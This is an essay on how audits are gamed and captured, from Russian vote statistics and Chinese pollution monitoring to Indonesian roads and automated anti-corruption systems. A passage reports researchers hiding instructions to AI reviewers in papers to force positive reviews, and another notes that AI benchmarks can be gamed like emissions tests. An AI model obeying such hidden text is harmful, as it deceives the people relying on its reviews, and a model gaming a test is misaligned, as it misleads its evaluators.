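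The best-known method comes from Sergei Shpilkin, a physicist who has analysed Russian elections since 2007. Khairutdinov (2026) explains in *About 60% of Paper Votes for United Russia Might be Fabricated* that the method assumes the ratio of votes between parties should not change with turnout. Suppose a polling station has 1,000 registered voters, 400 of them vote, and 120 of those (30%) choose the ruling party. If officials add 300 ballots for that party, turnout rises to 70% and the party's share to 60%. On a chart of every polling station, those without added ballots form a dense cluster, and the stuffed ones trail away from it towards high turnout and high support for the ruling party.

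The assumption is not exactly true, since a loyal village may honestly vote in large numbers. Meduza's *Proof that Russia's 2026 State Duma elections were the dirtiest parliamentary elections* (2026) distinguishes anomalies, which statistics can reveal, from falsification, which only a court can establish. It adds that clear anomalies usually reflect falsification and can vanish when an observer is present.

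*Unum facit, aliud vastat* (Alexander Shpilkin, 2021) describes how the commission made the data harder to collect in stages. After disputed regional elections in 2018, people discovered that the public site still held the original versions of results that officials had later altered. The commission blocked every web address containing the word "version", but people could get past the block by encoding the address differently. In December 2019 it removed automated access from its rules. It then added a CAPTCHA, a test meant to let people in and keep programs out. Analysts protested, and the head of the commission's IT centre resigned over the affair, according to Meduza's *Controversy over disabling automatic downloads of election results* (2020).

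The restrictions continued anyway. The commission limited each internet address to about 100 requests an hour, which ordinary visitors would never notice. Collecting the summary reports for one national election requires almost 3,000 requests, which would take about 30 hours at that rate. Opening the pages of all 98,000 polling stations would take nearly six weeks.

On 19 September 2021, the last day of voting for the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, analysts found that the commission had scrambled the results on its website. The page looked normal in a browser, but anyone who copied a figure from it got gibberish or a different number. The underlying code was full of misplaced table cells and stray characters, which a program on the page put in order for display. Within two days Alexander Shpilkin had worked out how that program did it and written code to do the same. Soon afterwards,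 Sergei Shpilkin used data from 96,840 polling stations to estimate the true vote share of United Russia, the ruling party, at 31–33%, compared with an official figure of nearly 50% (Shpilkin, 2021, *2021 State Duma elections*).

The barrier lasted two days, and Sergei Shpilkin told Yapparova (2021), in *Electronic voting must die*, that he thought delay was its purpose. If the first reports after a vote make the ruling party look strong, members of the elite have less reason to switch sides, and a correction days later comes too late to change their minds. He also suspected that the people who ordered the scrambling understood its limits less well than the staff who carried it out.

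The head of the commission, Ella Pamfilova, told TASS that its systems had faced unprecedented cyberattacks during the election. Attacks might justify limiting requests, but they do not explain the scrambling, because a server has to send a scrambled page as often as a plain one. The measure had little effect on Russia's formal record. International IDEA's *Does the country publish the election (voting) results online?* still answers "yes" for Russia in October 2021, with the qualification that the results are not machine readable.

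Electronic voting has hidden more than scrambling did, because a script can unscramble published numbers but can't recover detail that officials never released. When Russia offered online ballots in several regions in 2021, Sergei Shpilkin complained that nobody could study a million votes lumped together. By the Duma election of September 2026, about 80% of Moscow's votes were electronic, and the commission published them without a breakdown by polling station, so Khairutdinov had to leave the city out of the analysis.

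The state has also acted against the analysts themselves. In October 2022 police broke down the door of Sergei Shpilkin's Moscow home and searched it while he was abroad. Novaya Gazeta Europe could not establish why (*Electoral analyst Shpilkin has his home searched*, 2022). The Justice Ministry has put him on its register of "foreign agents" (Electoral Politics, *Sergey A. Shpilkin*). Ivan Shukshin, another analyst, who had built a copy of the commission's site without the CAPTCHA, is also on the register (Electoral Politics, *Ivan A. Shukshin*). According to Human Rights Watch, the label excludes people from many parts of public life, and since 2023 the law has also penalised anyone who assists them.

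Election analysis is probably not the only reason for these measures. The government added a third analyst, Roman Udot, to the register in April 2026. According to OVD-Info, a group that tracks political persecution, the official grounds include spreading false information about the electoral system and opposing the war in Ukraine. Whatever its motives, the government has made election analysis dangerous after failing to keep the numbers from analysts for more than two days.

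Withholding the data has not stopped analysts from estimating fraud. Khairutdinov estimated that 18.4 million of United Russia's 30 million paper votes in 2026 may be fraudulent. *Here's How We Know Russia's Elections Were Fixed* (Shukshin, 2026) gives a range of 9 million to 18 million across different methods. United Russia was nevertheless on course for 355 of the Duma's 450 seats.

### Closing the interface

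A social media company holds nearly all the evidence about what it shows to whom. Outsiders can get some of it through an interface the company provides, by scraping (collecting web pages with a program), or by asking users to donate records of what they see. Companies have closed off or restricted all three, usually citing privacy or their rules on scraping.

The easiest way for a company to withhold data is to ban scraping in its terms of service. TikTok's terms allowed non-commercial scraping in 2021, but by the end of 2022 they banned automated collection for any purpose. Urman and colleagues see no obvious downside for a company that forbids too much, and their dealings with platforms suggest that researchers are not always the target. A representative of one large platform told them that the company did not object to their scraping but kept the ban to stop competitors. Another platform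 gave them permission by message but, on its lawyers' advice, refused to confirm it in a form that a journal could see.

Researchers who rely on a company's informal tolerance have little protection if the company dislikes their findings. In 2020 a US court held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that creating fake accounts to test websites for discrimination is not a crime, even if the terms of service forbid it. But a company can still sue, and a researcher on a short contract may be unable to afford to defend even a case they would win.

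Facebook has used the privacy argument most, and it had reason to be careful. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, an academic's quiz app collected data on tens of millions of users, most of whom had never opened it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined the company $5 billion in 2019 and imposed a privacy order.

The argument fitted New York University's Ad Observatory poorly. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them, along with the reasons Facebook gave for showing them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, citing unauthorised scraping, the privacy of people who had not consented, and its obligations under an FTC order. The researchers answered that these people were advertisers, whose names appear on the ads. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and backed the researchers.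 The FTC's head of consumer protection then wrote to Facebook that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

Facebook had a better privacy argument against AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studied how Instagram ranked posts by collecting volunteers' feeds. Those feeds included posts by friends who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch said that its server deleted the friends' data on arrival and that anyone could check this in its published code. AlgorithmWatch still ended the project in July 2021, after what it saw as a threat of legal action. If privacy was Facebook's only concern, an agreed inspection of the code and the server would have addressed it without ending the study.

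Privacy had much less to do with the end of CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Journalists and researchers had used it for years. Meta shut it down in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, and said that its new Content Library was more complete. The library does hold data that CrowdTangle lacked, but researchers must apply for access, and most commercial newsrooms do not qualify. Meta therefore replaced a tool that many of its critics could use with one for which it sets the conditions of access, much as an AI company decides which outsiders may test its models.

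In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, ended the free interface that many academics relied on. That year it also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published reports on hate speech on the platform. X accused the group of scraping in breach of its terms and of improperly obtaining data through an analytics service. It sought damages for advertising revenue lost after the reports, which is hard to reconcile with a concern for users' data. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the suit, concluding that its purpose was to punish the group for its speech. X appealed.

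In the European Union, researchers no longer depend entirely on the company's goodwill. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) describes how Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers attached to a research organisation apply to study a particular risk that a very large platform may pose to society. If a national regulator approves them, it asks the platform for the data on their behalf, and the platform must supply the data or offer an effective alternative. Britain's Online Safety Act only required the regulator to report on researchers' access and issue guidance.

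The same article covers data that is already public, and this provision led to the first penalty. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act. It found that X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves and that its application process put needless obstacles in their way. The fine also covered misleading "verified" badges and a deficient archive of advertisements. Two months earlier the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also made it too hard for researchers to get public data.

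Even when the law grants a right to a platform's data, the platform prepares the extract. Checking whether anything is missing requires a second source that the company did not prepare, such as data donated from volunteers' browsers. But donated data can also be unreliable. The opposition in Belarus crowdsourced election results in 2020, and a year later Sergei Shpilkin warned that a single ill-intentioned contributor could noticeably spoil a whole dataset collected this way. A platform's critics or friends could do the same to browser data, so the volunteers need to be recruited carefully, and there need to be enough of them to compare their records.

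## Gaming the measure

Complete records can still mislead an auditor, because the people under audit may have arranged their affairs to suit the score. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes gaming as gaining an unintended advantage by methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. In its example, a school learns that pupils from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school starts admitting children on that basis, parents can fill an attic with books nobody reads, which raises the count without making their children any better prepared.

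An official can lower a contract's risk score by inviting a fourth company to bid. This makes the contract harder to rig if the company is independent, but not if it belongs to the official's cousin. Software that only counts bidders gives the same score in both cases, so a falling score is weak evidence of better conduct. The most convincing studies of gaming therefore use a second measure that the audited party had no reason to influence, such as a satellite reading or a sample dug out of a road.

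### Moving the line

Hardt and colleagues model gaming as a contest between a "Jury", which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a "Contestant", who sees the rule and can change their features from x to y, at a cost c(x, y), before the Jury applies it. Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so a Contestant who would be rejected gains 2 by becoming acceptable, and does so whenever some acceptable y costs less than 2 to reach. The Jury wants its verdict to match the truth about the original features x. Because it cannot change its rule after publishing it, it needs one that still works after everyone has responded.

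Suppose an audit tool gives each public contract a risk score and flags those at 50 or more. Assume for simplicity that contracts with a true score of 50 or more are corrupt and all others are honest. The official responsible can lower a score, perhaps by splitting an order or padding the paperwork, and escaping a flag is worth the trouble of lowering it by up to 10 points. A contract at 55 has to drop just over 5 points to get below the line, so the official lowers its score. A contract at 60 would have to drop just over 10, which isn't worth the trouble. Corrupt contracts with true scores from 50 to just under 60 therefore escape being flagged.

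An auditor who expects this can move the line to 40. A contract at 50 would then have to drop by more than ten points, so the official doesn't try, and the tool catches every corrupt contract. But the tool would now also flag honest contracts from 40 to just under 50, unless the officials responsible pay up to 10 each to lower them. If there are 1,000 such contracts, spread evenly over the range, those officials pay about 5,000 in total. The Jury's payoff in the model depends only on correct verdicts, so it gets the highest possible payoff from the lower line however much honest officials spend.

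The auditor also has to know how much gaming costs. If shifting a contract by one point costs only 0.5, an official can move it almost 20 points for less than 10, and corrupt contracts up to just under 60 escape again. If each point costs 2, honest contracts from 45 to just under 50 cost too much to shift, and the tool flags them. Both costs can apply at once, since a large contractor with a compliance department can probably adjust its paperwork for less than a small firm can. The tool would then clear the large contractor's corrupt contract at 59 and flag the small firm's honest one at 46.

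Hardt and colleagues prove that a fast algorithm can find a nearly optimal rule from past examples if the costs of gaming are "separable". Roughly, this means that each state has a value, and the cost of moving from one state to another is the difference between their values, as when a family with 50 books buys 50 more. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. They tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Although they estimated the cost of gaming only roughly, their approach beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

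The model treats every change as cosmetic, so it understates the value of some measures. If the cheapest way to lose a point were to advertise a contract for longer, spending the 5,000 in the example would make competition more open. An auditor may gain more from choosing measures that reward real improvements than from placing the line ideally.

### Writing for a machine reader

Investors now use software to read American public companies' annual and quarterly reports in bulk. *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a paper from the economics research organisation NBER, reports that machine downloads of these filings rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016. Investors are not auditors in the legal sense, but they score what companies disclose and can withhold money from those that score badly.

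The simplest software measures a report's tone by counting negative words from a list. General-purpose lists work poorly on company reports because they include words such as "liability", which is routine in accounts. In 2011 the finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list designed for financial writing. Investors could use it in their programs, and companies could use it to see which words to avoid.

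*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether companies adapted to their machine readers after the list was published in 2011. It compares companies with many and few expected machine downloads, and words on the list with words that only the general dictionaries treat as negative. After 2011, companies with many expected machine downloads avoided the listed words more than the other negative words. If they had simply become more optimistic, their use of both kinds of word should have fallen.

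The effect was stronger among companies that needed outside finance and those at lower risk of lawsuits over a misleading tone. This fits the strategic classification model, in which people game a measure more when the benefits are larger or the drawbacks smaller. Cao and colleagues also found that audio software rated speech from companies with many machine readers as more positive and excited.

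Companies kept adapting their wording after the software improved. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that takes account of a word's context, so swapping a listed word for a synonym should be less useful against it. Cao and colleagues used its release as a second test, which also linked the fall in negative tone to machine readers. The study measured how companies wrote, not how far the new wording misled investors. A company that replaces "loss" with "challenge" in its commentary still has to report the loss in its accounts.

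Companies now get advice on writing for chatbots too. *The New Rules of AI-Readable Disclosures* (2026), published by the public relations trade site Everything-PR, recommends consistent names, numbers clearly tied to what they describe, and specific descriptions of risk, so that ChatGPT or Claude will summarise a filing accurately. The site's readers sell such advice, so the article is better evidence of demand for it than of its effect. Most of the recommendations would also help human readers, and a company that followed them honestly would improve its disclosures.

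In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 research papers from 14 institutions. The researchers had used white text or tiny type to tell the software to give only positive reviews. One defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who used AI where conferences had banned it. That defence would be more convincing if the researchers had asked the software for a harmless but recognisable phrase instead of praise.

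In the model's terms, hidden text is a form of gaming that takes almost no effort. If one invisible sentence can move a score as far as its author likes, no threshold is strict enough, and the reviewer has to remove the text before the software processes it. Nikkei's count shows that people tried this, but not how many reviews they changed.

### Good behaviour on schedule

An auditor's measurement can be accurate for the day it is taken but a poor guide to the rest of the year. For example, some American air monitors run only one day in six, on dates known in advance. This schedule saves money because staff have to collect each filter and send it to a laboratory. In 1993, the EPA estimated that a site cost about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 with daily readings.

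Zou used 13 years of satellite data from the areas around 1,193 sites that monitor particle pollution every sixth day, and found 1.6% less of it on monitored days than on other days. There was no such gap around sites with daily monitoring, or around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants, most of which follow the same six-day calendar but have no legal limit to enforce. After 490 of the particle sites closed, the gap in their areas disappeared. Weather and weekly traffic are very unlikely to explain this pattern, since neither follows a six-day cycle that stops when a monitor closes.

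Pollution was only 1.6% lower on monitored days on average, but the gap was largest when a county most needed low readings. It exceeded 7% when the county's recorded pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms, and it was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. If a county had 16 micrograms on ordinary days and 7% less on monitored days, its official average would be 14.9, which is within the limit.

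The air really was cleaner on monitored days. When a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days it used to cover and barely changed on the others, which suggests that polluters had been briefly cutting emissions rather than postponing them. Residents got cleaner air one day in six, although the official record made it appear that they got it every day.

Zou suspects that local governments helped to coordinate the cuts, because factories would struggle to organise this among themselves and do not usually see the previous month's readings. Cities were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, and it does not prove that officials also called the factories. Gaps were often large in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which run at about 60%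 of capacity and can move a day's work to another day. Moving work would be expensive for coal plants, which often run around the clock.

Volkswagen used software in its diesel cars to cheat on the official American emissions test, which puts a car on rollers and takes it through a fixed sequence of speeds. The software detected the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and switched on the full pollution controls. On the road it relaxed them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions with portable instruments while driving the cars. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million vehicles worldwide contained the software.

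A county has to lose production or issue an unpopular warning for each clean day. Volkswagen's code cost almost nothing to run once its engineers had written it, so the company could use it in every test of every car. Any test that looks different from ordinary use can be gamed this way, including the public benchmarks developers use to compare AI models.

### What continuous measurement fixed in China

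Continuous, automatic data collection removes the collection schedule and can also remove the official who enters the numbers. Until 2012, local environmental bureaus in China collected pollution readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. Meeting official targets helped local officials win promotion, and those targets had come to include clean air. The government then connected the monitoring stations to a system that transmits readings in real time. It kept the same equipment and method for measuring PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across), so a sudden change in the readings could not be due to new instruments.

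*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) found that reported PM10 rose immediately and stayed higher after monitoring was automated at 654 stations. The increase was about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with an average of 99.5 after automation. Satellite data for the same areas showed no jump, so local bureaus had apparently been leaving out roughly a third of the pollution.

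Greenstone and colleagues also tested 74 cities individually. The increase was statistically significant in 33 of them, compared with about two expected by chance, and was more than 75 micrograms in 12. Poorer and more polluted cities had hidden more. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after automation, but the new numbers may not have been the only cause, because the government was also publicising the dangers of pollution at the time.

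Regulators told the researchers that officials typically had reported selectively or entered false values. This is fraud, which goes beyond gaming as Hardt and colleagues define it. Automation works well against this kind of fraud because officials no longer select or enter the data. It does less to stop people from tampering with the air that the instrument samples, and Chinese media have reported cases of people spraying water in front of monitors. It also doesn't stop cities from winning over the firms that run the stations, a problem that *Strategic Capture of Monitors* describes.

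### Moving to what nobody checks

An audit can also reduce the misconduct it measures while encouraging another kind. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested this in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village's normal annual budget. Before construction began, officials in randomly selected areas learned that government auditors would examine their project and read out the results at a public meeting. Elsewhere the chance of an audit was about 4%.

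After the villages finished the roads, a separate team of engineers dug core samples to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel each road contained. Surveyors checked local prices and asked villagers what the project had paid them. On average, this independent estimate of spending was about 24% lower than what villages said they had spent. The certainty of an audit reduced this gap by eight percentage points.

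The auditors inspected the accounts and the road but did not check whether workers were related to the people in charge. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the project, and relatives of the project head were 14 points more likely. Only about 30% of the households surveyed had such work, so these are large increases.

One innocent explanation is that a project head who expects an inspection may want reliable workers and trust family most. If so, other well-connected villagers should also have been hired more often, but Olken found no significant increase for them. Relatives of officials were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. He considers this suggestive of nepotism but not conclusive. Even if it was nepotism, the audits were probably worthwhile, because unskilled labour made up only a fifth of spending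 and relatives who drew a wage presumably did at least some of the work.

Public bodies in Chile can buy through an open auction, in which any qualified company may bid, or give a contract directly to a supplier they choose. The government was promoting auctions, but *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) found that audits led officials to use fewer of them, and that small, local and incumbent firms then won more of the contracts.

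The cause was the auditors' checklist, which was longer for auctions because an auction has more steps than a direct contract. Auditors made about 51 checks on an auction and found about 4.5 infractions, compared with 19 checks and 1.8 infractions on a direct contract. Both rates are roughly one infraction for every 11 checks, so officials were no more careless when they ran auctions. Auditors had more chances to catch them making a mistake, and an auction was twice as likely to lead to a formal investigation.

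Gerardino and colleagues measured the response using the scores that Chile's comptroller gave public bodies in 2011 and 2012 to choose which to audit. The scores depended largely on size, and bodies just above certain cut-offs were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited than similar bodies just below. Those just above also put 7 to 9 percentage points less of their spending through auctions, and direct contracts made up most of the difference. More than half of the increase in direct contracts was justified as an "emergency", a justification known to be easy to abuse. Being above a cut-off didn't change whether most bodies were audited, so the effect of an actual audit must be larger, but the data are too noisy to estimate how much larger.

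Prices rose by 10% to 15% for the standardised goods with the largest switch to direct contracts. That estimate covers a small part of public spending and may be a poor guide to services, which are harder to compare. The effect on auctions also shrank by about half in the second year.

An honest official who worries about the consequences of an infraction has a good reason to choose the procedure with fewer steps. In a survey of 213 procurement officers, fewer than a fifth thought dismissal or criminal penalties were very likely after an infraction, but 73% considered the overall consequences at least as bad as losing 5% of their income. Many expected a reprimand or damage to their career.

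Software that adds up red flags could easily repeat Chile's mistake on a larger scale, because the most transparent procedures leave the most data to search and so can collect the most flags. It would help to divide the number of infractions by the number of checks, and to examine the same number of steps in each contract. Chile's comptroller responded to the study by making audits of direct contracts more likely.

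### Secret rules and published rules

The obvious defence against gaming is to keep the scoring method secret, and Chile provides some evidence that this works. The comptroller kept its score for selecting audits secret, and Gerardino and colleagues found no sign that public bodies had manoeuvred to get below the cut-offs. Officials could learn about the audit checklist, however, from an audit or from colleagues elsewhere, and they adapted to it. But a ministry cannot easily shrink to avoid an audit, so public bodies might not have gamed the selection score even if it had been published.

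The contract example shows why secrecy can work. Suppose officials know their own scores, but know only that the line is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60. Shifting a contract by one point within that range lowers the chance of a flag by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.5 to an official who values escape at 10. The official gives up 1 to make the shift, so nobody does it. The auditor can leave the line at 50, and honest officials don't have to alter their contracts to look clean.

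Keeping the threshold secret also gives it a market value. If the threshold is 50, an insider can warn an official that the tool will flag a contract at 52. The official can then save 10 by paying just over 2 to move the contract below the threshold, so the warning is worth almost 8. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results. A contractor with a hundred contracts can compare those the tool flagged with those it passed, while a firm with a single contract learns very little. Secrecy therefore works least well against large firms and people with friends in the audit office.

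Secret scoring rules also hide the auditor's errors. Anyone who knew the formula behind Australia's Robodebt scheme could show by hand why it produced false debts, but a supplier who receives an unexplained score of 57 cannot check it. Secrecy also makes favouritism easier. An auditor could flag opponents' contracts at a score of 50 and allies' contracts only at 70, and no outsider could prove it from a handful of decisions. This is a serious objection to undisclosed scoring rules, such as those in Ukraine's automated checks on officials' wealth, however well they prevent gaming.

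How much an auditor should publish depends partly on how hard the measure is to fake. Companies that see a list of suspicious words know what to delete, whereas builders who know that engineers will dig up a road have a reason to use enough gravel, which is what the auditor wants. Where a measure is easy to fake, the auditor can show the full rule to an independent reviewer and tell each flagged party why it was flagged. Some information will still leak, but someone outside the audit office can look for errors and favouritism.

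An auditor can also publish the rules but keep the timing or selection of checks unpredictable, as Brazil did with its audit lottery. Air monitoring is harder to randomise because local staff need notice to handle the filters. Zou doubts that even a calendar drawn at random each January would stay secret from polluters. More frequent checks may be simpler. Around sites that took readings every third day instead of every sixth, the gap was less than 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou still found signs of gaming at sites far from any daily monitor.

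## Taking control of the auditor

People game a measure when they can't control the auditor. Those with more power can pay the auditor, choose who does the job or write the auditor's instructions. Control can come from below, when an official or a firm buys a lenient report, or from above, when whoever runs the audit decides whom to target. Automation can make a lenient report harder to buy, but it does little to stop control from above and may well make it easier.

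### What an honest auditor costs

Economists usually analyse the bribery of inspectors with a model that Jean Tirole introduced in 1986. It has three parties: an official, a supervisor who can see what the official does, and a government that can't. When the supervisor finds evidence of misconduct, the official will pay to suppress it. The government therefore has to make reporting worth at least as much to the supervisor as the bribe.

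Suppose a supervisor's report would cost the official S. The official will pay up to S for silence, but a bribe is usually worth less to the supervisor, who has to hide the money or accept it in an awkward form. If the supervisor gets only a share k of the bribe's value, the largest bribe is worth kS to them, so the reward for reporting must be at least kS. With S = 400 and k = 0.5, the reward must be at least 200.

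Heavier penalties raise the reward needed to keep a supervisor honest. If S doubles to 800, the reward has to rise to 400. Familiarity also raises it, because old colleagues can trade favours with little waste. With S back at 400 and k at 0.9, the reward has to rise from 200 to 360. Governments can lower k by rotating supervisors or barring them from later jobs with the firms they inspected. But a supervisor who earns 200 for each report has a reason to accuse innocent people unless somebody checks the accusations.

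An official cannot bribe a program, but can bribe the people who set its thresholds, choose its data and review its flags. A reviewer can dismiss a correct flag, much as staff in Ukraine allegedly falsified checks on officials' wealth.

The person who controls an AI auditor's settings may be able to collect far more in bribes than a human inspector could. Suppose 50 guilty officials each face a penalty of 400, and half of any bribe is lost in transit. If each official has a separate inspector, the government has to offer each inspector 200 to keep them honest. If one administrator can exempt anyone from the software's checks, the government has only one person to keep honest, but that person could sell 50 exemptions, worth up to 10,000 to the administrator. However, one administrator is easier to watch than 50 inspectors, the software can log every change to its settings, and an administrator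 who sells 50 exemptions has to trust all the buyers to keep quiet.

### When the polluter hires the auditor

In many industries the audited party pays the auditor, so it doesn't need to bribe anyone. The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each factory hired its own audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The rules limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, and the regulator could disqualify firms that filed false reports.

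*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. In the model's terms, k was close to 1 because the fee for a lenient audit was legal and nobody had to hide it.

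The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

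The colleges repeated the measurements at a sample of the ordinary plants and found that audits under the old system were often wrong. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as just within it, at 75–100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

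The new arrangements cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution where the researchers had assigned and paid them. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the drop, because it rules out the explanation that the experiment attracted more honest firms. Auditors under the new arrangements still put 39% of particle readings in the suspicious band just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

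Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with independent auditors (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so a plant slightly over it had little reason to clean up. The size of the average effect also depends on a few extreme plants, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it.

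The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Better pay without repeat measurements would leave room for bribes, and repeat measurements would do less if factories could still choose auditors known to be lenient. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, because the pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began.

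The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves. A permanent scheme would give factories more time to find a way round it, and would need another source of money, such as a levy on the factories.

### Rigging the draw

Official rules require Madagascar's customs service to assign import declarations to inspectors at random, so that importers cannot pick a friendly one. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the country's main port followed this rule by looking for pairs of inspectors and customs brokers that came up more often than they would by chance.

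Somebody was manipulating the random assignment of declarations to inspectors. Declarations that were not randomly assigned carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to call them fraudulent. After a third party took over the assignment, a new form of manipulation revived the corruption. Chalendard and colleagues estimate the losses at about 3% of all taxes collected and attribute most of the losses to a few inspectors and brokers.

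So a random draw is only as reliable as the control over the computer that makes it. Better information does not solve this problem either. In a separate trial at Madagascar's customs, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) found that giving inspectors better information helped to curb fraud, but corruption appeared to weaken the effect. An automated audit would have the same weakness if its flags were excellent but went to a bribed reviewer.

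### Keeping the price of a bribe secret

A government can also make it harder for an official to know how large a bribe to offer. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) analyses a supervisor who earns a wage w and loses it with probability q after suppressing evidence. Taking a bribe costs the supervisor qw on average, so the official must offer more than qw.

Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that misconduct is worth 100 to the official and a report costs 400, and let q be 0.25. If all supervisors earn the same, each needs 400 more than they could earn elsewhere. A bribe then costs the official at least 100, which uses up the whole gain from the misconduct.

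Suppose the government secretly pays the extra 400 to a random quarter of supervisors and nothing extra to the rest. If the official offers a small bribe, three-quarters of supervisors will accept it, but the other quarter will report the misconduct, which costs the official 400. The expected loss is 100, which cancels the gain. A bribe large enough for every supervisor to accept would also cost 100. The government therefore gets the same deterrence for an average of 100 per supervisor instead of 400. With more levels of secret wages, the average falls to about 55.

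Ortner and Chassang show that in this simple case, secret random pay cuts the cost by more than half whenever the penalty is at least twice the gain. They compare it to Operation Ampscam, in which New York police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them, so contractors could not tell which inspectors were safe to bribe.

The scheme fails if supervisors can prove what they earn, since an official who saw a supervisor's payslip would know how much to offer. It can also backfire when supervisors already differ in how much they dislike taking bribes, because lowering one supervisor's pay sometimes makes bribery easier by more than raising another's makes it harder. Equal pay is then better, but a government would rarely know in advance whether this was the case.

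The same analysis applies if reviewers earn the same pay but face different risks of being caught, which is easier to arrange in automated audits. An audit office could recheck some reviewers' dismissed flags much more often than others', and tell only the reviewers concerned. This would cost little, and reviewers would find it harder to prove how often they are rechecked than to prove their salary. But the result is still theoretical, and it assumes the government wants honest reports.

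### Who could switch off Zero Trust

In Gujarat, the regulator had authority over both the auditors and the factories. By contrast, the local governments that decided whether to keep China's Zero Trust programme often employed the officials it checked.

Nearly all the public evidence about the programme's troubles comes from one South China Morning Post article, *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (Chen, 2019). The Chinese Academy of Sciences developed the system with the Communist Party's discipline bodies. It mapped officials' families and friends and looked for events such as an unusual rise in savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract in a relative's name. It alerted the authorities when it estimated that the chance of corruption was above a set level.

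The programme covered 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative area, all of them fairly poor and far from the centres of power. One researcher told Chen that this was meant to avoid large-scale resistance among bureaucrats, especially the most powerful. The U4 blog post gives fear of such resistance as the reason the programme ended, but the original article gives it as the reason the programme was small.

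Even in those places, some governments stopped using the system. The researchers named Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan province. Zhang Yi, a discipline official in Ningxiang, also in Hunan, said his agency was one of the few still using it and was under enormous pressure. He is the only user the article names. A party official in Xiushui county, who asked for anonymity, said that no officials were willing to hand over the necessary data but that they usually complied "with a bit of pressure".

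Fear of exposure is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is thin because the researchers were anonymous and the local governments did not reply to the newspaper. There were also legitimate reasons to stop using the system. No law authorised a computer to search the protected databases, and the system was poor at explaining how it reached its conclusions. Many officials also had less to fear from it than one might assume from the 8,721 people it caught, because most of those people received a warning or minor punishment and kept their jobs.

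### The growth of Zhejiang's system

Automated audits of Chinese officials continued to spread after 2019. Zhejiang province launched a system in 2021 to supervise what it calls "grassroots public power", and in 2022 extended it to 40 areas of government under the guidance of the party's central discipline commission. *用AI查贪官* ("Using AI to catch corrupt officials"), a commentary (马江博说趋势, 2026), cites figures on the system from the commission's official newspaper. The system connects 153 databases, holds 6.4 billion records of officials' actions and runs more than 2,900 models, mostly human-written rules. By August 2025 it had produced 198,000 red alerts, of which 73% proved correct. Discipline bodies had received 59,000 leads from it and recovered 1.409 billion yuan.

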